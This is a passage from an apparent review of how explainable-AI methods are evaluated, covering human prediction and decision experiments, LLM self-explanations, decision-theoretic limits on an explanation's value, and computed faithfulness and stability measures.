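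The experiment provides even less evidence about which method is best. Each *p*-value compares showing a method's explanations with showing none, not with showing another method's. On the census table, LIME gained 6 points more than Anchor, but the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −6 to 19, assuming the two groups are independent.

Students in the Prototype condition were also learning about a different system from those in the LIME condition. Prototype is a neural network that classifies each case by its similarity to stored ones, and Hase and Bansal trained it separately, starting from the layers of the original network. Its accuracy was nearly the same as the original's on text (80.6% against 80.9%) and slightly lower on the census table (81.9% against 83.5%). Prototype's 9.53 points may reflect a model that is easier to predict, a better explanation, or chance.

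Practice could also have raised the scores, since the students saw the same cases twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. It probably contributed little, because scores barely rose with several of the methods. Students could see the explanation while answering the counterfactual tests, but in the forward tests they could not look back at the explained examples, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned from them.

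Individual items suggest why explanations so often failed to help. One network judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film positive, and Anchor explained this with a rule that had that word as its condition. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the network judged it negative. The rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the edited one. Only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were correct after people had seen explanations, and no method raised accuracy above the first round.

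Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They then checked whether students who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict the edited case correctly. For text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the census table, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Both intervals include zero, so the study did not show that ratings predict correctness. However, they also include an increase of 5 percentage points per rating step, which would make a large difference between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6.

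*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, tested image feature attributions with 1,150 participants. How much each method helped varied widely across three realistic scenarios, which suggests that no single ranking of methods would hold everywhere.

### Rules and weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, investigated why the best method changes from task to task. They trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. They approximated each network in two ways. The Weights explanation gave a number for each attribute, and participants could multiply each number by the attribute's value and add the results. The Rules explanation was a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. Both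 explanations described the network as a whole, not a single output, and the researchers chose test cases so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them.

The 340 participants, all from Prolific, worked with weights, rules or a mixture of both. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check. Each participant did 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others. In the counterfactual trials, they had to change one attribute to flip the network's output, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed.

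In the forward trials, people in the Rules group were much more accurate when they could see the tree (78.7% against 63.9% on mushrooms, and 74.8% against 63.9% on wine). The Weights group did about equally well either way. When the explanation was visible, the Rules group was more accurate than the Weights group on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). When it was hidden, the Weights group was more accurate on wine (72.3% against 63.9%). Flipping the output was harder. On wine, the Weights group succeeded in 43.6% of trials and the Rules group in 26.8%, but on mushrooms the groups did not differ significantly.

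Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people find rules easier to read than to remember, but that they internalise weights. The data fit this, but the trials with hidden explanations are not a baseline in Hase and Bansal's sense, because participants had already seen the explanation in other trials. Participants were also told the network's output after each forward trial. The Weights group's similar scores could mean that people had memorised the weights or, especially on mushrooms, that the weights never helped them much. Including a group that never saw an explanation would have distinguished between these possibilities.

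In the trials with visible explanations, the tree could also leak the answer. The screen didn't show the tree's prediction, but anyone who followed its branches correctly would have scored 90%, even without understanding how the network worked. Rules also had an advantage on the mushroom data that may not carry over to other data, because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree and the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear.

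The researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations, and identified seven strategies. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others relied on their impression of which attributes were high and which way each one pushed the output. With rules, they followed the branches or tried to recall them. When they had to flip an output, some repeated a change they had made earlier.

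The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person with limited memory and noisy judgement who picks among these strategies. The value of a strategy *s* is

$$V(s)=U(s)-\gamma\,T(s)$$

where *U* is the probability that the strategy succeeds, *T* is the expected time it takes and γ is how much the person minds spending time. They fitted the model to each participant's answers. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 in forward trials and 0.72 in counterfactual ones. Since the model had been fitted to those same participants, the correlations don't establish how well it would predict new ones.

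In the simulations, how well an explanation worked depended heavily on how people used it. When weights were shown for the wine task, accuracy was 73.3% for users who went by impressions and 48.1% for those who did rough arithmetic. On the mushroom task, arithmetic did better, by 62.7% to 52.8%, perhaps because the numbers were smaller. A short tutorial on the right strategy might therefore change which explanation method performs best. Simulated users also favoured rules over weights when both were available, because following the decision tree took about 9 seconds instead of 11. They did so even on the wine task, where weights were slightly more accurate.

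CoXAM suggests a reason for the Rules group's poor results in the counterfactual trials on wine. It attributes about 43% of the group's counterfactual trials to repeating an earlier change, the least accurate strategy. Larger changes also succeeded more often in the simulations, because the explanation and the network change their predictions at slightly different points. People with rules tended to make small changes, possibly because they remembered an exact threshold and moved just past it. These are inferences from a fitted model, and nobody directly observed the 340 participants' strategies.

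### Letting people edit the input

Asking people to predict a system's outputs may not detect what they have learned if they have learned only a few facts about it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore asked people both to predict a model's output and to edit the input to lower the model's confidence in that output. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so participants had few assumptions of their own to rely on. They could change a review's wording but not the experience it described, and they saw the model's confidence update as they typed.

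The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, alternated between two training reviews with explanations and one test review without, so they avoided the long gap that Hase and Bansal's students had found difficult. The table gives the results for BERT, a language model from 2018. Two of the explanations came from a simple linear model the researchers trained to imitate BERT.

| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Test outputs flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
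|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients (a gradient-based method) | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Prediction was about the same in all five conditions, and no explanation significantly improved it. But people who had seen the cue words flipped 18.7 percentage points more of the outputs than people who had seen no explanation (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). The weights alone had a smaller and less certain effect. Integrated gradients helped people edit, but only while the highlights were visible.

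Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks because they can detect differences that prediction tasks miss. But editing tasks favour some kinds of explanation. A list of words that BERT associates with genuine reviews is close to a set of instructions for editing, and about one edit in five used a word from the list. LIME's highlights apply to a single review, so they were bound to be less useful for the next one.

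### When language models explain themselves

Newer studies test explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that didn't affect the model's next answer.

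The gain also depended on how the researchers produced the related questions. It was 6 points when they added background facts to the original question and −2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the related question.

Many researchers now use a second language model in place of human participants. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which this model reads a description of the task, studies examples with explanations and predicts new outputs. The results often look better than those with people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of themselves raised the accuracy of other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the substitute model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared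 with 50% by chance, so its gains are poor evidence about what people would learn.

The size and even the direction of the effect can depend on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models. With the explanations, the weaker models predicted better and the stronger ones worse, because the explanations contained confident and often false claims about what would change the output.

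Language models can also predict a system's outputs well without explanations, despite Hase and Bansal's safeguards. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced correct and incorrect outputs so that always predicting the right answer would score only 50%. On several datasets, models that had seen no examples or explanations still scored above 70%. To score 70%, a model that matches every correct output must also match 40% of the incorrect ones. It can do so by attempting the task itself and making the same mistakes as the system on difficult cases. Shared mistakes can therefore raise the score even when the cases are balanced, and the same could happen with people.

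One remedy is to replace the category names with numbers, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the predictor has to work out what the label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately worthless explanation that only stated which name belonged to which number. It outscored every real method they tested. It gave no information about how the system classified anyone, but it gave the predictor the names it needed to do the task alone. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using tasks that the predictor can't already solve.

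Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured this shortcut in another way. They gave a predictor the step-by-step reasoning that the language model Llama-3 had written before answering a question about a passage. The reasoning improved predictions of Llama-3's answers to other questions about the passage by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three-quarters of the gain may have come from information that would help anyone answer questions about the passage, rather than from information about Llama-3.

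### Predicting well and deciding badly

A person can take such shortcuts too, because one fact can stand in for another, as in the bail experiment. An officer who looks only at missed payments may predict most decisions correctly even if the system relies on postcodes where missed payments are common. To detect her mistake, a test has to include applicants from those postcodes who have never missed a payment. Counterfactual tests are better suited to this than forward ones because the researcher can change only the postcode, but someone has to suspect the postcode first.

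Prediction tests also measure whether people can tell what the system will do, but someone who uses its advice needs to know whether the advice is right. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, came closer to testing this by asking 50 people whether a system had answered questions correctly. The questions required two steps, such as finding out who founded a company and then who his mother was. Half of the system's answers were right. People who saw only the question and the system's answer judged 58.2% of cases correctly, while those who also saw how the system answered each step judged 63.5% correctly. Seeing the steps without the system's answers to them did not help.

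Even a correct understanding of the system may not lead to good decisions. Arora and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) on models that estimated property prices. Participants could predict the output of a linear model with two features, but not of one with eight. They could not correct the mistakes of any of the models, including the two-feature one.

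## Do people make better decisions with one method than with another?

Decision studies test directly whether people know when to overrule a system. For example, a loan officer reads an application, the system's advice and an explanation, then makes her own decision. The researcher compares her decision with the true outcome. A bank would have to use old loans with known outcomes and leave out refused applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

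### Scoring reliance

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Some officers see explanations from method A and others from method B. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who rejects the system's wrong answer always gives the right one.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
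| Agreement with the system | 96 | 76 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 + 2 = 80 | 70 + 14 = 84 |

Officers using Method A agree with the system much more often than those using Method B, but they make worse decisions. They do no better than if they had accepted every answer. Officers using Method B reject 10 correct answers, but they catch 14 of the system's 20 mistakes.

Final accuracy depends on three numbers:

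$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

Here *p* is the system's accuracy, *a* is the share of correct answers that people accept and *r* is the share of wrong answers that they reject. Method A has *a* = 0.975 and *r* = 0.10, while method B has *a* = 0.875 and *r* = 0.70. If officers kept to these rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, final accuracy would be 88.75% with A and 85.75% with B. The ranking reverses when the system's accuracy is about 86%, and A does better above that point. Real officers might well behave differently with a better system, but because the ranking can depend on the system's accuracy, a study should report *a* and *r* as well as final accuracy.

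Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A bank may lose far more on an unpaid loan than on turning away a good customer, so it could reasonably prefer the method that leads to more mistakes if those mistakes cost less.

Agreement can also overstate reliance, because an officer who would have refused an applicant anyway agrees with the system's refusal without relying on it. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and count how often people switch. This distinguishes people who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it, although committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it.

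Time also matters, because officers who take twice as long per application can handle only half as many. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations from a language model made response times longer and more variable without improving average accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a comparison of several versions of the Shapley value that records accuracy, confidence and time. Researchers can use these measures together to spot an explanation that makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

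### The same methods on two tasks

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested the same kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main tree species in an area of forest was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they felt they knew more about crime than about forests.

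Each participant worked through 32 cases, some in which the model was confident and some in which it wasn't. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. A control group saw the model's prediction alone, and the other participants also saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance, which shows how much the model uses each feature in general.
- Feature contribution, which is a feature attribution for the prediction at hand.
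- Nearest neighbours, which are similar cases.
- Counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin asked whether each explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and calibrate their trust. On calibration, they distinguished appropriate trust from overtrust (accepting wrong predictions) and undertrust (rejecting correct ones). In the loan example, method A leads to 18 cases of overtrust and 2 of undertrust, while method B leads to 6 cases of overtrust and 10 of undertrust.

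The results differed greatly between the tasks. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations achieved none of the three goals on the forest task. On the crime task, feature contribution achieved more of the goals than the other kinds did. *Guided By AI* (2024) describes the benefits of feature contribution as greater awareness of the model's uncertainty and better-calibrated trust. Counterfactuals, which supposedly resemble the way people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to improve calibration. In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Wang and Yin later extended the work to three experiments and a more complex model, and feature contribution again did best on the task people knew more about.

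A plausible reason is that people must be able to judge a feature attribution to benefit from it. Most people have some opinion about whether a defendant's age should raise the estimate, but few have one about whether an area's elevation should count towards spruce. However, the two tasks also differed in their data, models and probably difficulty, so comparing them can't establish that knowledge made the difference. Participants also only reported knowing more about crime, and their reports may have been wrong.

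A bank therefore can't assume that feature contribution will help its loan officers just because it helped laypeople judge defendants. The bank has somewhat more reason to expect a benefit than if its staff were classifying forests, but it would still have to run its own test.

Rankings on other tasks also change, though some of the changes are hard to interpret. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives rankings from human participants on two datasets, one about people's incomes and one of short biographies. Nearest neighbours came first on both. LIME came below the control condition on the income data and above it on the biographies. However, people in the control condition saw no AI prediction, so comparing them with people who had LIME mixes the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation. People who had nearest neighbours or LIME all saw the prediction, but those with nearest neighbours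 also saw the neighbours' true outcomes. These outcomes are extra evidence about the case, and they might help even someone who learned nothing about the model.

### Saliency maps in 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's output. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without explanations, 26 found a benefit from the maps, 33 found no effect and 14 found that the maps made people's performance worse. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. The counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

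Within individual studies, the explanation method was the factor that most often affected performance. But most studies varied the method and hardly any varied the task, so there were far more chances to find an effect of method. When Müller compared results across studies, the task mattered a great deal and the method surprisingly little. Comparisons across studies are weaker evidence, because studies with different tasks also used different models, images and participants. Still, an experiment with one system and one task cannot show whether the task matters more than the method.

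Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as spotting a bias or predicting an output, from tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. Saliency maps were most useful for finding biases, because they show which parts of the image the network uses. They rarely helped laypeople or experts classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. Müller attributes the few apparent successes to weak comparisons, such as with random guessing, or to particular experimental conditions. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues warned about other types of explanation that results from tasks about the AI may not carry over to real decisions.

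The effect of the maps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, the maps helped mostly when it was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when it was right. In one medical study, the maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but also led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. An experiment with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients might show no overall effect, even though the harm could outweigh the benefit at a screening clinic, where most patients are healthy.

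There are exceptions to this pattern. Saliency maps consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart when the maps were shown as feedback during training. In a study of experienced chess players, the choice of method made a large difference. One kind of map helped them choose moves, while two others made their choices worse by highlighting too many squares or too few. Müller's explanation is that maps help when the hard part is knowing where to look.

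### Accepting more or judging better

Explanations can change how much advice people accept without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) reports numbers that distinguish these two effects. In a survey that closed in July 2022, 139 people, many of them from a university, looked at images that two neural networks had classified. They saw the correct label and one explanation, but not the network's answer, and judged whether that answer was right. The answer was right in half of the cases.

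Five of the explanations were heatmaps. The sixth showed the network's confidence scores for its three highest-ranked answers. The table is in order of overall accuracy.

| Explanation | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | Difference (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 35.6% | 39.6 | 69.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 20.5 | 60.3% |
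| LRP | 74.8% | 58.3% | 16.5 | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 11.6 | 55.8% |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 9.0 | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 6.5 | 53.2% |

Participants who saw SHAP explanations doubted 78.1% of the AI's wrong answers, but also 66.5% of its right ones. Labarta and colleagues conclude from the first figure that SHAP was by far the best method for helping people question the AI. However, someone who calls every answer wrong will catch every mistake without understanding the network. The difference column is a better guide because it is zero for anyone who ignores the explanation, however suspicious they are. SHAP did worse than Grad-CAM on that measure, although the five heatmap methods were close enough that Labarta and colleagues considered them similarly helpful overall.

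The confidence scores were significantly better than every heatmap. However, the task was the reverse of a real decision, in which the officer knows the system's answer but not the truth. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reported similar results on a more realistic task, where people were right 63% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75% of the time. Confidence scores affected how much people trusted individual predictions, while explanations had no such effect and, if anything, slightly lowered accuracy.

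A demanding control condition should therefore include the system's confidence. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), the control group sees the prediction, the system's confidence in it and the system's accuracy on test data, and the other groups see explanations based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals.

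*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2021) found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but that explanations didn't significantly improve this ability. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

Studies from 2026 found much the same with explanations in ordinary language. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that people followed a fairly accurate AI more often when it gave explanations. Their decisions didn't improve on average, because they became less discerning about which predictions to follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations did improve people's overall use of the advice, but the increase in their willingness to follow it didn't differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice (*p* = .387). People's overall use of advice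 can improve just because they accept more of it from a mostly accurate system. The study also found no measurable fall in how often people corrected wrong advice, so it leaves open whether explanations made them slightly better at judging the advice.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares four conditions: no explanation, feature importance, ordinary counterfactuals and counterfactuals that give a range of values. It presents the explanations as sentences, tables or graphics, so that the effect of the layout isn't mistaken for the effect of the method. In some trials, participants estimate both the true value and the AI's prediction, which separates their knowledge of the task from their knowledge of the system. The experiment did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for ordinary counterfactuals.

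### How much could any explanation have helped?

When two methods lead to the same accuracy, both may be poor, or there may have been little to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to distinguish these possibilities.

A system might be right in 80 of 100 cases, with an explanation that flags 25 of the 100. The system is right in 10 of the flagged cases (40%) and in 70 of the other 75. An ideal user would reverse the flagged answers and accept the rest, making 15 + 70 = 85 correct decisions. If nothing else in the applications helps to identify the system's mistakes, nobody can do better than 85%, whatever explanation they see.

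Guo and colleagues compare this ceiling with the best score of someone who has to treat every case alike. Here, that means accepting every answer and being right 80% of the time. In symbols,

$$\Delta=R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad R_X=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where *x* is the information about a case, *a* is the action (accept or reverse), *s* is whether the system is right and *u* is the score, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The user picks the better action for each kind of case, so $R_X$ is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 0.85. Subtracting $R_\varnothing$ = 0.80 leaves 5 points. A bank that cares more about some mistakes than others can change *u*.

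The *theoretic value*, Δ, is the same for SHAP, LIME and every other method. A program computes each explanation from the application and the system's output, so an ideal reader who already has both learns nothing new from the explanation. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract everything from the information they have.

The *human-complementary value* is the part of the gain that people don't already capture. Suppose officers without explanations reverse 10 of the 25 flagged answers, 6 of them wrong and 4 right. Their accuracy is then 82%, so only 3 points of the gain remain. Guo and colleagues calculate this value from what an ideal reader could infer from the officers' decisions, not from the officers' own accuracy. If officers notice something useful but act on it badly, it doesn't count as information they lack.

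The *behavioural value* of an explanation is its causal effect on actual people, which researchers estimate by randomly assigning participants to see the explanation or not. If accuracy rises from 82% to 83%, the explanation has produced one of the three available points. Reporting the one-point gain without the three-point maximum would make the explanation look almost useless.

The 5-point limit applies to gains over accepting every answer. Officers who reject a lot of good advice might start at 74% and gain 11 points from an explanation, but they could have gained 6 of those points by simply being told to accept every answer. The limit also assumes that officers know nothing beyond the application. The officer who knew that the applicant had missed her payments while in hospital has information the system lacks, so the limit for that officer is higher. Guo and colleagues suggest testing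 for such knowledge by checking whether people's decisions improve on what the recorded features alone can predict.

They also measure how informative an explanation is without the rest of the case. For a chest X-ray model, similar cases were more informative about whether a disease was present than LIME or SHAP, but all of them were much less informative than the full record. The human decisions in this example came from a program that read radiologists' reports, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how doctors behave.

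#### Two earlier experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and similar examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so most of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations.

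*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people were right only 51.1% of the time on this task without help, so they had a lot to gain. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* points out that the AI in the original experiment was so much better than the participants that anything that made them trust it more, even indiscriminately, would have improved their decisions.

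The other experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. When people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They argue that researchers could have predicted the result from a pilot study without explanations.

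#### Does an explanation have to prove the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) give a different reason why explanations so often fail. They argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. For instance, a route drawn through a maze is easy to check, but a SHAP chart doesn't let a loan officer check whether an applicant will repay. Müller considers the saliency-map results consistent with this view.

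Guo and colleagues disagree, and the flag shows why. An officer who sees it can't verify any particular answer, since 40% of the flagged answers are right, but reversing them all still gains 5 points. So verification isn't necessary in principle, as long as the explanation helps people recognise where the system is unreliable. Fok and Weld may still be right about most existing methods, because few come with a warning that the system is usually wrong when the chart looks a certain way, and officers would have to discover that from experience.

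#### Why a null result is weak evidence

Small possible gains need large experiments. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of decisions needed in each condition:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, *n* is about 900, assuming the explanation delivers the full possible gain. If it delivers half, *n* rises to about 3,800.

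The decisions also have to be independent, but decisions by the same officer aren't, because some officers are better than others. If each officer makes 30 decisions and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the researcher needs 2.45 times as many decisions. That raises the number in each condition from 900 to about 2,200, which requires 74 officers instead of 30.

Comparing two methods is even harder. The same limit applies to how much either can improve decisions, and if both help a little, the difference between them will be smaller than the gain from either. An experiment with a few hundred decisions per condition could easily find no difference between a perfect explanation and a useless one. That result would be due to the task and the sample size at least as much as to the methods.

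#### Looking for unused information

Researchers can also design an explanation around what people miss. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to show which features carry information that people's own decisions don't yet reflect. In an online experiment, participants who saw this chart alongside an ordinary SHAP chart reduced their errors more than those who saw only the ordinary chart or no explanation. However, the participants who improved most had two charts instead of one, so the extra material may have contributed to the gain.

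Changing how decisions are made sometimes helps more than adding an explanation. *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses 16 conditions from earlier experiments in which people received advice with explanations, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. It compares the results with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice, while the procedure raised it by 3 percentage points. The procedure did worse in some of the hotel-review conditions, where people's own judgements were barely better than chance, and it needs a second person for every disagreement.

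## What can be measured about explanations without people?

A researcher can use computed measures to score ten explanation methods on thousands of loan applications without recruiting anyone, while an experiment with people may need thousands of decisions to detect a small gain. Most computed measures are meant to test faithfulness. Others test whether an explanation is stable, or whether it depends on the system at all.

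### Removing features

A removal test checks an explanation's ranking of the features by removing them in that order. For the refused loan, SHAP ranks missed payments first, then loan size, then income. The program replaces the missed payments with a *baseline*, a value that stands for the absence of information, such as zero or the average, and records the system's new estimate. It then also replaces the loan size, then the income, and so on. If the ranking is right, the estimate should fall steeply at the start. A common score, called deletion, is the area under the curve of these estimates, so lower is better. With photographs, the program might black out pixels.

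Deletion uses only the order of the features. *Faithfulness correlation* also uses the sizes of the attributions. The program picks many random groups of features, replaces each group with baseline values and checks whether the output falls furthest for the groups with the largest total attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the definition as

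$$\text{score}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

where *S* is a random group of a fixed size, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with that group replaced and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature *j*. A perfect score is 1. The experiments in *VARSHAP* (2025) used 100 groups of six features and two kinds of baseline.

### How the baseline can decide the winner

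Suppose a system computes a risk score *f* = 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is the number of missed payments and *b* is the number of other loans. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 6. If the baseline is someone with no missed payments and no other loans, (0, 0), her missed payment contributes 2 and her other loans contribute 4, which explains why she scores 6 rather than 0. If the baseline is a typical applicant with no missed payments and three other loans, (0, 3), the contributions are 2 and 1, which explains why she scores 6 rather than 3. Each explanation is correct for its baseline, but the most important feature changes from the other loans to the missed payment.

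A removal test also requires choosing a baseline. The table shows the faithfulness correlation of each explanation when the program removes one feature at a time.

| Contributions of *a* and *b* | Test replaces features with (0, 0) | Test replaces features with (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 and 1 | −1 | +1 |

Each explanation gets a perfect score on the test that shares its baseline and the worst possible score on the other test. The scores are this extreme because a correlation between two pairs of unequal numbers can only be +1 or −1, but the bias also exists with more features. Colin and colleagues mention this bias as a known criticism of removal tests.

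Some methods have a baseline built in. Integrated gradients computes

$$\phi_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\bar x$ is the baseline. This is the feature's distance from the baseline multiplied by the average slope of the output along the way. In the example the slopes are always 2 and 1, so the method returns 2 and 4 for a baseline of (0, 0). A researcher who runs integrated gradients with zeros, and then removes features by setting them to zero, has given it an advantage. LIME's bars are slopes, so here they would be 2 and 1. As slopes they are exactly right, but they would score −1 on the same test.

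Repeating the test with several baselines shows whether a method's lead depends on the choice of baseline. Methods can also differ in how finely they divide an input. *NObSP* (2026) tests coarse heatmaps by removing whole regions, because removing single pixels doesn't suit them. It argues that no single measure is neutral across families of attribution methods.

### Inputs that could not exist

Removing features also creates inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph with hundreds of black squares. A loan application with an income of zero and a large mortgage may be just as unusual. If the output falls, the missing feature may have mattered, or the system may be responding unpredictably to an unusual input.

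A procedure called ROAR deals with this by retraining the network after each round of removal, so that it adapts to the gaps. But the retrained network is a different system. If it stays accurate without the missed payments, other features may contain the same information, and the original system may still have relied on the missed payments.

Even a removal test that works as intended may measure something other than what the user wants to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes features that help a model although they have no statistical relationship with what it predicts. Suppose the size of the error varies from scale to scale, and one scale reads 2 kilograms too low, so it shows 3 kilograms for an object that weighs 5. A model that adds the known error to the reading gets the weight exactly right. The error alone carries no information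 about the weight. Yet if the test sets the error to zero and leaves the reading at 3, the model's output falls from 5 to 3, so the test counts the error as important. The altered record is also impossible, since a scale with no error would have shown 5.

Haufe and colleagues show that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to such features, as do removal tests. They conclude that faithfulness to the model isn't enough for purposes such as scientific discovery or deciding what to change in the world. Their objection has less force for someone who only wants to know how the system computes its output, because the model in the example does use the error, but a bank that wants to know what makes people default needs a different test.

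### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical applications should usually get similar explanations. To measure this, a program adds small random changes to an input, explains each altered copy and records how far the explanation moves. One such measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, is

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

or the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. *VARSHAP* used ten altered copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Larger changes or more copies could produce a different value. *XAI-Units* (2025) describes a similar measure, max-sensitivity, as a test of robustness, in contrast to tests of faithfulness.

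Stefanowski also lists the requirement that identical inputs get identical explanations. LIME can fail this because of its random sampling.

An explanation can easily be stable without being informative. For example, one that attributes every refusal to missed payments is perfectly stable. Conversely, if the bank's system applied a different rule to applicants under 25, a faithful explanation would have to change abruptly at that age.

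### Randomising the system

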